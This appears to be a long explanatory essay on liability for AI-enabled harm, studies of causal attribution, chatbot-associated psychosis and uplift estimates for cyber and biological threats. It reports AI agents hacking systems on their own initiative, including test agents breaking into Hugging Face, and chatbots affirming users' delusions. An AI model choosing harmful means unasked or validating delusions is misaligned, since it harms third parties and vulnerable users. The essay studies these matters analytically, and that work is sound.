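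On this view, people are also responsible for their own decisions. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the hosts of a New Year's party knew that one guest tended to drink too much. He drove home drunk and hit another car, killing one person and severely injuring three. The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously held that the hosts owed no duty to an injured passenger who sued them. The chief justice wrote that an adult guest "does not park his autonomy at the door". If hosts were responsible for their guests' driving, they would have to supervise them, which most guests would find insulting. A company responsible for its customers' crimes would similarly have a reason to monitor every customer, although most mean no harm.

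### Where the comparison with cancer fails

Cancer research can't be used to settle whether this view is right, because a mutation doesn't make choices. Nobody would excuse a factory that pollutes the air just because a mutation started the tumour. The man with the grudge, however, has to decide to use the software, so he both starts the process and takes the last step before the harm.

The four risks in the invented example could be the same whether the initiator is a mutation or an intention to attack, and in both cases the promoter would add 80 injuries. But on this view only the intention gives the supplier a defence, so the defence depends on the kind of initiator and not on how much harm the promoter adds.

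This makes the view much less useful for some of the harms people attribute to AI. A predisposition to psychosis isn't a decision, and someone in a psychotic episode is hardly acting in a free and informed way. A chatbot's maker can't easily say that this person chose the harm, even if the person broke the terms of service. OpenAI has cited such violations in court as part of a misuse defence. A flaw in a computer network isn't a decision either, although someone does decide to exploit it.

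### When misuse is the reason for taking care

Robert Rabin, a law professor at Stanford, developed the main alternative in his article *Enabling Torts* (1999). A tort is a wrong for which the injured person can sue. According to Landsman's *Introduction* (1999) to the symposium that included the article, Rabin began with lawsuits against gun manufacturers and connected them to cases that had seemed unrelated. In one, *Tarasoff*, a psychotherapist didn't warn the person his patient intended to kill. In another, a landlord didn't protect a tenant from an intruder. Rabin thought that in all of them someone had put a dangerous thing in another person's hands and could foresee harm to a third person. This describes the gun cases well, but the therapist and the landlord hadn't handed anything to anyone.

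His idea resembles an older rule called *negligent entrustment*. If a car's owner gives the keys to a man he knows is drunk, and the man runs someone over, the victim can sue both of them. Handing over the keys was careless only because the man might drive badly, so his bad driving can't excuse the owner.

A Virginia court reasoned similarly in *Hines v. Garrett* (1921). A railway conductor had made a young woman get off a train at an unsafe place between stops, and strangers raped her as she walked to the station. The court accepted that a third person's independent act normally relieves an earlier wrongdoer of responsibility, but held that this doesn't apply when the earlier wrong was exposing the victim to that act.

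The same reasoning also limits liability. Abrams gives the example of someone who carelessly hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it on another person's toe. Handing over the gun was careless because someone might be shot, so the person who did it isn't liable for the injured toe. The American Law Institute adopted this test in the third edition of its *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of US law. Under the *Restatement*, an enabler can be liable for another person's wrongdoing if the enabler's conduct was careless because it risked that wrongdoing. A jury then divides the damages between them.

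Goldberg and Zipursky object that American courts don't generally do this. Negligent entrustment applies almost entirely to cars and guns, and to people who still control them. Most states that have considered the question don't count an outright sale as entrustment, whatever the seller knows about the buyer. In *Vince v. Wilson* (1989), Vermont's highest court did allow a claim against a woman who had paid for her grandnephew's car. She knew he abused drugs or alcohol, had no licence and had failed several driving tests. But other courts have rejected claims against parents and banks that helped bad drivers buy cars. Courts also rejected the claims against gun makers, and Congress restricted such lawsuits in 2005.

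Goldberg and Zipursky think that courts rely on narrower grounds when they do hold an earlier wrongdoer liable. Suppose a speeding driver crashes and leaves her car sticking out into the road. A minute later, a careless driver hits the wreck and bounces off it into a pedestrian. The first driver is liable along with the second, because speeding endangers people even if everyone else drives well. Careless gun marketing, by contrast, is dangerous only because someone may misuse a gun. In terms of the four-number table, the speeding driver adds to the promoter-alone risk, while the gun marketer is closer to a pure promoter. If Goldberg and Zipursky are right, then when the initiator is a criminal's intention, American courts are most reluctant to hold suppliers of pure promoters liable.

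Some courts have since been more willing to consider whether someone other than the person who did the harm is also responsible. In 2015 a driver in Georgia hit another car at 107 miles per hour while using a Snapchat filter that displayed her speed. She had told her passengers that she wanted to post a picture of the car going 100. Snapchat banned illegal use of the filter in its terms and told users in a pop-up message not to use it while driving. The trial court dismissed the injured man's claim against Snapchat, partly because it thought the driver's crime had broken the causal chain. In 2022 the Georgia Supreme Court disagreed. According to Abrams, it left a jury to decide whether the design was unreasonable and the harm foreseeable. One judge dissented, arguing that the court had to give some weight to the criminal nature of the speeding.

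### One tool and two buyers

Suppose a company sells software that searches networks for flaws. Security teams use it to find and fix those flaws, but an intruder can use it to get in. A man with a grudge against his former employer buys a copy online, and the software company knows nothing about him. Now suppose he instead tells a salesman that he wants to use the software to break into his former employer's network, and the salesman sells it to him anyway.

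Hart and Honoré's test gives the same result for both sales. The break-in is equally free, deliberate and informed whether or not the man announced it, so he is the cause and the software is a condition. But the salesman who heard the plan has behaved much worse than a company that sold a copy to a stranger.

A supporter of the view can explain this by saying that the salesman took part in the man's wrong. Goldberg and Zipursky call this *attribution*. Someone who knowingly and substantially helps another person carry out an attack is also liable for it as a wrongdoer. The supporter can therefore object to what the salesman joined in without saying that he, rather than the man, caused the break-in.

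The reasoning behind negligent entrustment distinguishes the two sales more directly. Selling useful software to a stranger isn't careless just because a few strangers are criminals, but selling it to someone who has announced a break-in is, because the buyer will probably carry it out. The break-in therefore can't excuse the seller. The employer might still lose in many American courts, because this was a sale and not a loan.

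The announcement does not seem to create a duty to warn the employer under *Tarasoff*. The duty in that case came from a therapist's responsibility for a dangerous patient, and a salesman has no comparable responsibility for a customer. Cardi (2009) reports that most US jurisdictions have adopted some version of *Tarasoff*. Some limit the duty to explicit threats against an identified person, and the man has made such a threat.

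The two approaches can therefore agree about both sales. They disagree about cases in between, such as a salesman who receives the man's plan in an email and carelessly fails to read it. He hasn't knowingly helped anyone, so attribution doesn't apply, but he may well have been negligent.

A more important case is a seller who knows that some customers will misuse a product but not which ones. If one buyer in 10,000 intends to break into a network, a company with a million customers can expect to have sold to about 100 intruders. Courts have mostly not held sellers liable on the basis of this kind of knowledge. Car manufacturers know that dealers will sell some of their cars to incompetent drivers, and a federal appeals court dismissed a claim against a fertiliser manufacturer whose product terrorists had used in a bomb.

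Rabin's approach seems better here if the company has left out a cheap and effective precaution, such as checking that buyers own the networks they want to search. The company has then been careless before any intruder decides to act. The many honest customers are a good reason to keep selling the software, but they don't justify leaving out a check that would barely affect them.

Goldberg and Zipursky could accept making such a check compulsory. They address only when an injured person can sue, and leave open whether governments should regulate enablers and whether enabling a crime is morally wrong. Someone can therefore believe that responsibility for an attack stays with the attacker in a lawsuit and still support safety rules for AI companies.

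An AI company may also learn more about its customers than most sellers do. If it runs the model as a service, a user may type a plan into a conversation that the company can scan, and the company can cut off the user's access. Running a service is therefore more like lending a car than selling one. Releasing an open model is more like a sale, because the company gives up control.

### How people judge a hack by an AI system

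Hart and Honoré's argument relies partly on how ordinary people think, which researchers can test. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies with participants from the UK and the US. Participants read about an AI system that hacked accounts at a fictional bank or, in one study, a person who did so at an AI system's request. They rated from 0 to 100 how far each party had caused the losses. They also rated each party's blame, how well it could have foreseen the outcome, and how likely the losses would have been without it. The ratings didn't have to add up to 100.

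In the second study, about 160 people each read one of three versions of the scenario. The user either told the AI to make money by hacking the bank, asked it only to "generate money quickly", or mentioned that he wanted funds for a political campaign. In the last version, the AI decided for itself that money would increase its influence.

| Who chose what | User's causal rating | AI's causal rating |
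|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the means | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the means | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| AI chose the goal and the means | 48.0 | 78.1 |

When the user ordered the hack and the AI carried it out, participants rated the user as more of a cause than the AI. They saw the two as about equally necessary, giving similar estimates of how likely the losses would have been without the user and without the AI. Hart and Honoré describe this kind of selection, in which people choose between two necessary factors by looking for the one that acted freely.

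Once the AI chose the means, participants rated it as the greater cause. They seem to have treated its decision much like a person's intervening act. Whether the AI also chose the goal made no significant difference.

The third study swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. Carro and Lagnado compared the results with those of the second study to see how people rate a human and an AI in the same role.

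| Part played | Human's causal rating | AI's causal rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hack | 82.0 | 56.3 |
| Carried out an order to hack | 84.4 | 62.2 |
| Asked only for money | 50.9 | 27.4 |
| Chose to hack after being asked for money | 92.7 | 79.5 |

The human's rating was 13 to 26 points higher in every row. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as bound to follow its instructions, whereas a person can refuse. This explanation is plausible but untested, because they didn't measure how much control participants thought each party had. The groups being compared were also recruited separately, with average ages of about 38 and 45, although that seems unlikely to account for such large gaps.

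The fourth study added the AI's developer. In the version where the user ordered the hack, the developer had found in testing that the AI could attack banks and had released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants judged that the developer and the user caused the harm to a similar degree. They blamed the user more, but thought the developer was better able to foresee the harm. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the developer had skipped the tests, and participants judged that the developer and the AI caused the harm to a similar degree.

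Mentioning the developer lowered the ratings for the user, especially when the AI had chosen the means, but hardly changed those for the AI. The drop is surprising because this version also said that the user had left the AI unsupervised, which should have counted against him.

In the last study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. This made little difference when the user had ordered the hack. But when the user had asked only for money, his causal rating was 25.0, about half the 50.9 he received when the AI was a single system. The tool received 78.4 and the language model 68.7. Carro and Lagnado also report that dividing the AI lowered its rating from 79.5 to 68.7, but 68.7 is the rating for the language model alone. The tool's 78.4 was almost the same as the undivided AI's 79.5.

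These results matter for trials because, under the *Restatement*, jurors decide whether a harm falls within the risk that made someone's conduct careless, and how to divide the damages. A lawyer defending the user might benefit from talking about the developer and describing the AI as several components. But the participants read a few paragraphs in which the facts were certain, whereas jurors hear disputed evidence, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another. Every study also used the same kind of crime. The studies are therefore better evidence of the direction in which a description might push jurors than of the size of the effect.

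These findings can't show who ought to answer for the harm. The user made the same request whether the story described one AI system or two connected parts. If his responsibility depends on what he did, a more detailed description of the software can't have halved it. Carro and Lagnado present their work as a description of how people judge, not how they should. Hart and Honoré's supporters therefore still need the arguments about autonomy and the limits of liability, even if most people share their intuitions.

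### Systems that choose their own means

If a user asks an AI system for money and the system decides to hack a bank, the user didn't intend harm or freely and deliberately choose the hack. He may have been careless, for instance by giving a powerful system a vague goal and leaving it unsupervised. But when we trace responsibility back from the hack, we find no human decision to do harm that would let us stop before we reach the developer.

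A developer could argue that the AI's own choice was an intervening act, and the participants' ratings suggest that some jurors would find this argument natural. But on Abrams's account, the tracing ends only when the injured person has obtained full redress from someone. The AI owns nothing and can't compensate anyone, so the tracing has to continue to the people who built or deployed it.

Sometimes no user starts the harm. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human user had decided to attack the company. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so its position was closer to that of someone who keeps a dangerous animal than to that of a shop whose customer turns out to be a criminal. Goldberg and Zipursky note that owners of wild animals have traditionally faced a demanding form of liability, and it has never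 depended on whether the animal made a free choice.

The reasoning behind negligent entrustment leads to a similar result for a developer that releases such a system to the public. If the release was careless because the system might choose harmful means, the developer isn't excused when the system does choose them. The developer can still argue that it took reasonable care and couldn't have foreseen the choice, but it shouldn't be able to make this argument more easily by not testing for the danger. Carro and Lagnado's participants gave similar causal ratings to a developer that ignored its test results and one that never ran the tests.

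## Do chatbots start psychosis or worsen it?

Even if a chatbot's maker can't blame the choices of a user who became psychotic, it can argue that the user was already becoming ill and that the chatbot at most made the illness worse. This factual claim also comes up in lawsuits against chatbot makers. Researchers disagree about whether chatbots start psychosis or amplify it, and some doubt that they do either.

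### Psychosis, delusions and vulnerability

A *delusion* is a belief that someone holds with great conviction despite evidence against it. *Psychosis* is a broader loss of contact with reality, which can include delusions, hallucinations (such as hearing voices) and disordered thinking. Its boundaries are vague, and Nielsen and Osler (2026) point out in *Rethinking AI Psychosis* that the main diagnostic manuals usually leave the word undefined. They argue that psychosis involves estrangement from the world other people share, as well as odd beliefs. Someone who falls in love with a chatbot, or picks up a strange theory from it, may still live in that shared world.

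*An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) defines AI-associated psychosis as the onset or worsening of psychotic symptoms associated with intensive or prolonged chatbot use. The definition suits doctors, who have to treat both. But counting cases this way can't show whether chatbots start psychosis, because a person who has had schizophrenia for 20 years and gets worse counts the same as someone who was healthy last month.

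In the *stress-vulnerability model*, a common account of how psychosis develops, each person has some vulnerability, for example from their genes or an earlier illness, and an episode begins when stress pushes them past a threshold. A very vulnerable person may fall ill after a few nights of poor sleep, while a less vulnerable person could go through a bereavement and a divorce without an episode. In this model, vulnerability is the initiator and stresses act as promoters. A chatbot that affirms strange ideas could be one of those stresses.

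The model also makes it hard to tell whether chatbots can start psychosis. If everyone who has an episode must have been vulnerable, no evidence could show that a chatbot caused psychosis in someone who wasn't. Researchers can test this only if they decide in advance what counts as vulnerable, such as a family history of psychosis, earlier symptoms or recent drug use.

### Three explanations of the same cases

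Suppose a man talks to a chatbot for ten hours a day and then has a psychotic episode. There are three main explanations:

- **Starting:** the chatbot caused psychosis in someone who otherwise had little risk of it.
- **Worsening:** he was already vulnerable or ill, and the chatbot made the illness more severe or brought it on sooner.
- **Reverse causation:** the developing illness caused the heavy use. People in the early stages of psychosis may sleep badly, avoid their friends and become absorbed in strange ideas, and a chatbot will discuss those ideas at four in the morning.

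Different explanations may be right for different people, and one person's case can involve both worsening and reverse causation. An illness might lead someone to use a chatbot, which then makes the illness worse.

A chatbot can also be just the subject of a delusion. Nielsen and Osler mention James Tilly Matthews, who believed in 1810 that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him, though nobody thinks looms caused his illness. People have since had delusions about radio and television, so a delusion about ChatGPT isn't by itself evidence that ChatGPT started or worsened the person's psychosis.

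### A first episode with several possible causes

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, San Francisco, describes one of the most detailed cases. Ms A, a 26-year-old medical professional, had never had psychosis or mania. After a "36-hour sleep deficit" on call, she started using GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. She asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

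She spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot for information about her brother. It warned her that it could never replace him, but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life" and that she wasn't crazy. A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing she could communicate with him.

This was Ms A's first psychosis, but that doesn't show that the chatbot started it. She had a history of depression and anxiety, took a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and described herself as prone to "magical thinking". Pierre and colleagues list the stimulant and her lack of sleep as possible contributors.

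The effect of sleep loss is especially hard to separate from the effect of the chatbot. Ms A missed the first night's sleep because of her job, but she spent the second sleepless night talking to ChatGPT. If the conversation kept her awake, then the chatbot caused some of the harm that came from lack of sleep. A researcher who adjusted for sleep in the usual way would leave that harm out of the chatbot's estimated effect.

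Too many things changed at once for what happened next to serve as a test of withdrawing the chatbot. In hospital, doctors stopped the stimulant and gave her antipsychotics, and her delusions went away. Her psychiatrist later stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she went back to long conversations with ChatGPT. Three months after the first episode, when she had slept little because of air travel, the delusions returned.

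By then ChatGPT had moved her to GPT-5, a newer model that she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues say her second set of delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement, which suggests she could become psychotic without a chatbot agreeing with her. But the first episode may have made the second easier to trigger.

The chat logs do show that ChatGPT was more than the subject of Ms A's first delusions. It added new material to what she already hoped was true, whereas a television can't tell a viewer that her dead brother is waiting to hear from her. Pierre and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT helped the delusions form, but they leave open whether she would have become psychotic anyway. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* is more definite about its patient, and considers the chatbot one of several interacting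 factors rather than the primary cause.

### News reports and hospital records

Hamilton Morrin of King's College London and his colleagues have collected cases from news reports. According to Au Yeung and colleagues, the people in these cases hold one of three kinds of belief: that they are having a spiritual awakening or uncovering hidden truths, that the AI is conscious or godlike, or that a chatbot returns their love. Most cases begin with ordinary use and become stranger over time. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reports that Morrin's team found clear signs of delusions, but not the hallucinations or disordered thoughts that would suggest a long-term illness such as schizophrenia.

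Nielsen and Osler suggest that many of these people had acute and transient psychotic disorder, in which delusions appear suddenly and clear up within days or weeks. If so, the chatbots probably weren't just revealing early schizophrenia. But psychiatrists described such episodes long before chatbots existed, so a short illness isn't evidence that a chatbot caused it.

News reports are also a poor guide to how many of these people were healthy beforehand. Journalists rarely have someone's full medical history, and a healthy person losing touch with reality is more newsworthy than a patient relapsing. Pierre and colleagues suspect that careful histories would have revealed risk factors in some people the media described as having none.

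Medical records avoid some of these problems. Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including misspellings. According to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, they found 181 notes about 126 patients, and two researchers read each note independently. They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. The most common problem was worsening delusions, which they found in 11 patients.

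These numbers don't give the rate of harm. Eleven patients out of 54,000 is about one in 4,900, but the true number could be much higher because clinicians had no routine reason to ask about chatbots. The notes also can't show what share of chatbot users came to harm, because nobody knows how many of the patients used chatbots, and clinicians are more likely to mention one when something has gone wrong.

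The study also can't test whether chatbots start psychosis in healthy people, because everyone in it was a psychiatric patient. It could find only worsening, or new symptoms in people with other mental illnesses. *New research*, Aarhus University's press release about the study, says the study doesn't document a direct causal relationship. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, still thinks there is enough evidence to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness. That is reasonable as advice to patients, who can be careful without waiting for proof.

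The number of notes about harmful chatbot use rose over time, but Østergaard attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among staff.

### A survey that fits two opposite explanations

*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) reports a July 2025 survey of Americans aged 18 to 25. The analysis covered 952 people, 846 of whom had used generative AI. Participants answered a screening questionnaire about early symptoms of psychosis, and those who scored at least 20 for distress formed the elevated-risk group. A high score means a clinician is more likely to find that the person is at risk, but it isn't a diagnosis.

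People who had used generative AI scored about the same as people who never had. The difference was in how often they used it.

| Use of chatbots | Low risk | Elevated risk | Share at elevated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several times a day | 60 | 53 | 47% |
| Less often | 544 | 188 | 26% |

A survey taken at one time can't show whether chatbot use causes symptoms, symptoms cause chatbot use, or a third factor, such as loneliness, causes both. In the table, frequent users were nearly twice as likely as other users to be at elevated risk, which could suggest that chatbots cause symptoms. The same four counts also show that 22% of the elevated-risk group used chatbots several times a day, compared with 10% of the low-risk group, which could suggest that symptoms cause chatbot use.

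People at elevated risk were also more likely to think of a chatbot as a therapist (46% compared with 22%). About a quarter of them agreed that AI had shown them how others were trying to control their actions, compared with 6% of the low-risk group. This suggests many vulnerable people discuss suspicious or grandiose ideas with chatbots, but Buck and Maheux didn't examine the replies, which might have encouraged or gently challenged those ideas.

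Some of the questions also don't clearly measure delusions. For example, 27% of the elevated-risk group agreed that AI systems use their users' data to influence world events, but many people who are not psychotic believe that about technology companies.

### Simulated users and real chat logs

Researchers can use simulated users to study conversations that would be unethical to arrange for real people. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) used old Reddit posts to build two kinds of simulated user. One kind imitated people who had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia and hearing voices, and the other imitated people who didn't post about mental health. A language model played each user in a 34-turn conversation with one of three chatbots. A separate program scored how closely the text resembled posts from the mental health forums.

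The scores rose steadily for users based on the first group and stayed level or fell for the others, as we would expect if the chatbot were a promoter. But both kinds of user talked to a chatbot, so we can't tell whether the scores of users based on the first group would also have risen if they had talked to a friend or written in a diary. The chatbot's replies did make a difference in the simulation, because Shimgekar and colleagues found that the rise was much smaller when they had the chatbot adjust its replies to the user's current score.

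How well the simulation represents people is less clear. The simulated user is a language model instructed to write like someone whose posts it was given, so it may drift in ways a person wouldn't. Some of the forums were about excessive daydreaming and depersonalisation, the feeling of being detached from oneself, and people with these experiences usually know what is real. Shimgekar and colleagues say they measured delusion-related language and make no clinical claims.

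Real conversations are better evidence about people, although these come from a very unusual group. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the chats of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Most of them came through a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. A language model classified 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

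Mehta and colleagues then tried to predict each label from the earlier ones. In their model, the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that a message endorses a delusion are:

usual level for the speaker + influence of the other party's earlier delusional messages + influence of the speaker's own earlier delusional messages

Each message's influence fades as the conversation goes on. A user's delusional message immediately influenced the chatbot about 4.5 times as strongly, on this scale, as a chatbot's message influenced a user. But the user's influence faded faster, and after about two turns the chatbot's influence on the user was stronger. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest influence overall, on average roughly tripling the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. Once a chatbot had endorsed a delusion, it tended to stay consistent with what it had written.

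Mehta and colleagues' model predicted the messages significantly less well when they removed the chatbot's influence on the user. They take this as evidence of a feedback loop in which users tend to introduce delusional ideas and chatbots keep them going. In this account, the chatbot's role is close to that of a promoter.

However, the result shows only that chatbot messages help to predict what the user writes next. Suppose a user hints that the government is watching him. His message is still labelled "no delusion", because he hasn't quite said it. The chatbot picks up the hint and agrees, and in his next message he states the belief outright. The chatbot's message would help to predict that statement even if he had been about to make it anyway. Similarly, if a lack of sleep made his messages stranger through the night, the chatbot's messages could predict his without influencing them.

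Human raters disagreed with about a third of the labels that marked a user's message as delusional. Everyone in the study had experienced delusions, so the study can't show why most users don't. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't establish causation.

### Whether we would see more cases

Nielsen and Osler argue, without relying on any of these studies, that chatbots more likely aggravate existing problems than start psychosis. So many people use chatbots that we might expect many more cases if chatbots could cause psychosis in people without existing problems.

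This argument can rule out only a rise large enough to show up in the records. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30 people in 100,000 have a first psychotic episode each year, that half the population uses chatbots, and that chatbots cause one extra first episode a year per 100,000 users.

Chance alone makes the number of cases vary from year to year. If N cases are expected each year, the difference between two years has a standard deviation of about √(2N). A rise has to be at least about 1.96 times that to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

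| Population | First episodes expected in a year | Smallest rise that stands out | Extra cases from chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 300 | 48 (16%) | 5 |
| 10 million | 3,000 | 152 (5%) | 50 |
| 50 million | 15,000 | 339 (2.3%) | 250 |

The extra cases wouldn't stand out even in a country of 50 million. But if a chatbot had 800 million users worldwide, the same rate would mean it caused psychosis in 8,000 people a year.

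Real records are less sensitive than the table suggests, because the number of recorded first episodes also changes when drug use changes, clinics open or close, or doctors change how they diagnose. If these factors changed the total by 5% in the country of 50 million, that would be 750 cases, three times the effect of the chatbots.

The argument does rule out large effects. If chatbots caused psychosis in one user in 1,000 each year, that country would have 25,000 extra cases on top of the usual 15,000, and psychiatric hospitals would be overwhelmed. So Nielsen and Osler are right to doubt that chatbots commonly cause psychosis in healthy people, but a rare effect could easily go unnoticed. They also give no figures to show that first episodes haven't risen.

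Their argument also counts against some forms of the worsening explanation. Suppose all first episodes happen among a vulnerable 1% of the population, half of whom use chatbots. If using a chatbot doubled their risk, there would be 45 first episodes per 100,000 people instead of 30. A 50% rise would be obvious even in a population of 1 million. The lack of a large rise therefore limits how often chatbots can bring on first episodes in anyone, vulnerable or not. It is much weaker evidence about whether chatbots worsen the illness of people who have already had an episode, because those people aren't counted again.

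Chatbots could also bring first episodes forward without increasing the eventual number. If they made a tenth of first episodes happen six months early, and everyone started using them at once, there would be 5% more first episodes in the first year and no difference afterwards. If people took up chatbots gradually over five years, there would be about 1% more first episodes in each of those years, which would be almost impossible to detect.

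### What OpenAI's 0.07% measures

In 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. Au Yeung and colleagues note that nobody outside the company has validated the figure and that it doesn't separate delusions associated with AI from other psychosis.

Even an accurate figure wouldn't measure how much psychosis ChatGPT causes, because there is no baseline to compare it with. People with psychosis use chatbots too, and some write about what they are experiencing. Suppose 0.5% of users have a condition that can involve psychosis or mania, and one in seven of them shows signs of it in a given week. The figure would then be about 0.07% even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's mental health.

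Mistakes in detection matter a great deal when the condition is this rare. If a detection system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, that would be about 400,000 people, or more than two-thirds of the 560,000.

The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT is harmless either. If ChatGPT had caused 8,000 of the 560,000 cases, the percentage without them would have been 0.069%, which also rounds to 0.07%. To learn about causes, OpenAI would have to compare similar people who used ChatGPT differently, or follow the same people over time. Changes in the percentage after a new model replaced an old one could also help, as long as the detection method stayed the same.

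### Applying the four tests

The tests from cancer research need data that most existing studies lack. The most useful data would come from a large group of people who agree to share dated chat logs and their medical histories, and who answer questions about symptoms every month or so. These data could help distinguish between the explanations, which predict different results.

| Test | If chatbots start psychosis | If they worsen or hasten it | If illness causes the heavy use |
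|---|---|---|---|
| Each factor alone | More first episodes among heavy users with no known risk factors | More episodes only among heavy users with risk factors | No extra episodes among heavy users once early symptoms are taken into account |
| Order | Heavy use comes before any symptoms | Symptoms or risk factors come first, and decline speeds up after heavy use begins | Symptoms come first, and heavy use doesn't change their course |
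| Delay | Former heavy users still have a higher risk months after stopping | Heavy use can bring on a relapse after years of good health | Use rises only when a relapse has already begun |
| Withdrawal | New cases fall among people without risk factors | Relapses fall, or first episodes come later, among people with risk factors | Episodes continue at the same rate |

The evidence so far best fits the explanation that chatbots worsen psychosis. The Danish notes, the chat logs and Ms A's first episode all contain signs that chatbots strengthened beliefs in people who were ill or at risk. But nearly all of this evidence comes from people who were already ill when researchers found them. It therefore can't rule out that psychosis led to the chatbot use, and it is a poor test of whether chatbots start psychosis.

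Studying each factor alone will be hard because vulnerability is so easy to find after someone falls ill. Pierre and colleagues' list of possible risk factors includes caffeine, recent stress, an interest in the paranormal and a willingness to suspend disbelief. Almost anyone who becomes psychotic will have at least one of these, so researchers who look for risk factors only afterwards will rarely conclude that a chatbot started the psychosis. They need to record everyone's risk factors at the start, including those of people who stay well.

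The order test has to use the date of the first symptoms, not the date of diagnosis. Schizophrenia usually follows a period of milder symptoms, so heavy chatbot use in the month before a diagnosis may be a result of the illness. But some early warning signs might be effects of the chatbot. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes risk building up over days or weeks, and lists disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people among the harms that may come before a crisis. Time stamps in the chat logs could show whether someone lay awake and then opened the chatbot, or stayed awake because of it.

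A delay test would compare people whose last episode was a few months ago with people who have been well for years. If heavy use brought on relapses in both groups, the chatbot would probably be acting on a lasting vulnerability. But some vulnerability is temporary, so a conversation that is dangerous after two nights without sleep might be harmless a week later. Researchers would also have to compare people of similar ages, because the risk of a first episode changes with age.

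When a company retires a model or changes how it behaves, the effect on users could provide the strongest evidence available without an experiment. All users lose the old version at about the same time, whether they are well or ill, so their illnesses can't have caused the change. Researchers could compare the rate of psychotic episodes before and after it, and check whether the rate also changed among users of a different company's chatbot.

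OpenAI may already have created such an opportunity. Nielsen and Osler describe how the company made ChatGPT less agreeable when it introduced GPT-5, then friendlier again weeks later after users complained. If agreeable chatbots worsen psychosis, episodes among heavy users should have fallen after the first change and risen after the second. But a few weeks is a short time to detect these changes, and some users were upset about losing the old model, which could itself have made them ill. Others may have moved to another chatbot.

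Which chatbot people moved to also matters. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in matched conversations with distressed simulated users, with or without delusions. When the users had delusions, fewer than 5% of replies from GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion to any degree, compared with 53–61% for three smaller open models. A study that treats all chatbots as one exposure could therefore average a harmful model with several harmless ones and find very little harm.

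### What trials could settle

Mehta and colleagues say that it would be unethical to manipulate a chatbot's behaviour to provoke delusions, but a trial could test a safer chatbot instead. Researchers could, for example, randomly assign some users to a version that challenges delusional beliefs or ends very long conversations at night, while the rest keep the current version. They would still need to monitor both groups closely, stop the trial if one did clearly worse, and protect participants who became too ill to give informed consent.

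Testing whether a safer chatbot prevents relapses would take a much smaller trial than testing whether it prevents first episodes. Suppose 30% of people with a history of psychosis relapse each year, and a safer chatbot would reduce this to 25%. A trial would need about 1,250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But if the safer chatbot reduced first episodes in the general population from 30 to 27 per 100,000, the trial would need about 5 million people in each group. A hospital network could run the smaller trial, but only a company with a very large number of users could run the larger one, and it would need access to their medical records.

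## Measuring how much AI adds to biological and cyber threats

Trials are easier to run when the initiator is a person's intention to attack than they are for psychosis, because volunteers can do a harmless task that needs some of the same skills as an attack. Researchers use *uplift* to mean how much better people perform with an AI system than without one. But how much harm attackers do also depends on things other than how well they perform a task.

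### Attempts, success and severity

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, split the harm we should expect from a given kind of attack into three parts:

expected harm in a year = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

To measure how much harm AI adds, researchers estimate the harm from attacks with and without AI and take the difference. For example, suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year to break into company networks and 2% succeed. With AI, they make 150 attempts and 4% succeed, so the number of successful attacks rises from 2 to 6 a year.

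| | 2% succeed | 4% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attempts | 2 | 4 |
| 150 attempts | 3 | 6 |

Of the 4 added successes, more attempts alone would have produced 1 and a higher success rate alone would have produced 2. The fourth comes from the extra attempts succeeding at the higher rate, so it depends on both changes. If AI also made each successful attack 50% more damaging, total harm would be 4.5 times as high as before.

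Whether AI is a promoter or an initiator also depends on who makes the 50 extra attempts. It is a promoter if the same attackers try more often, and an initiator if the attempts come from people who would not otherwise have tried. In the second case, these new attackers would carry out 2 of the 6 successful attacks (4% of 50).

The distinction is less clear for someone who has had a grudge for years but never intended to act on it because he thought he had no chance of getting in. If an AI system makes success look possible and he tries, his attempt is an extra one, even though AI didn't give him his motive. In a count of attempts, he looks the same as someone who got the whole idea from a chatbot.

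Anterola and colleagues estimate the chance that a biological attack succeeds by dividing it into stages and multiplying the chances of getting through each one. Some stages mainly require information, while others require materials or practical skill. Suppose there are two of each, and an attacker has a 50% chance at each information stage and a 5% chance at each practical stage. The overall chance of success is 1 in 1,600. If AI raised the chance at both information stages to 100%, the overall chance would be four times as high, but still only 1 in 400.

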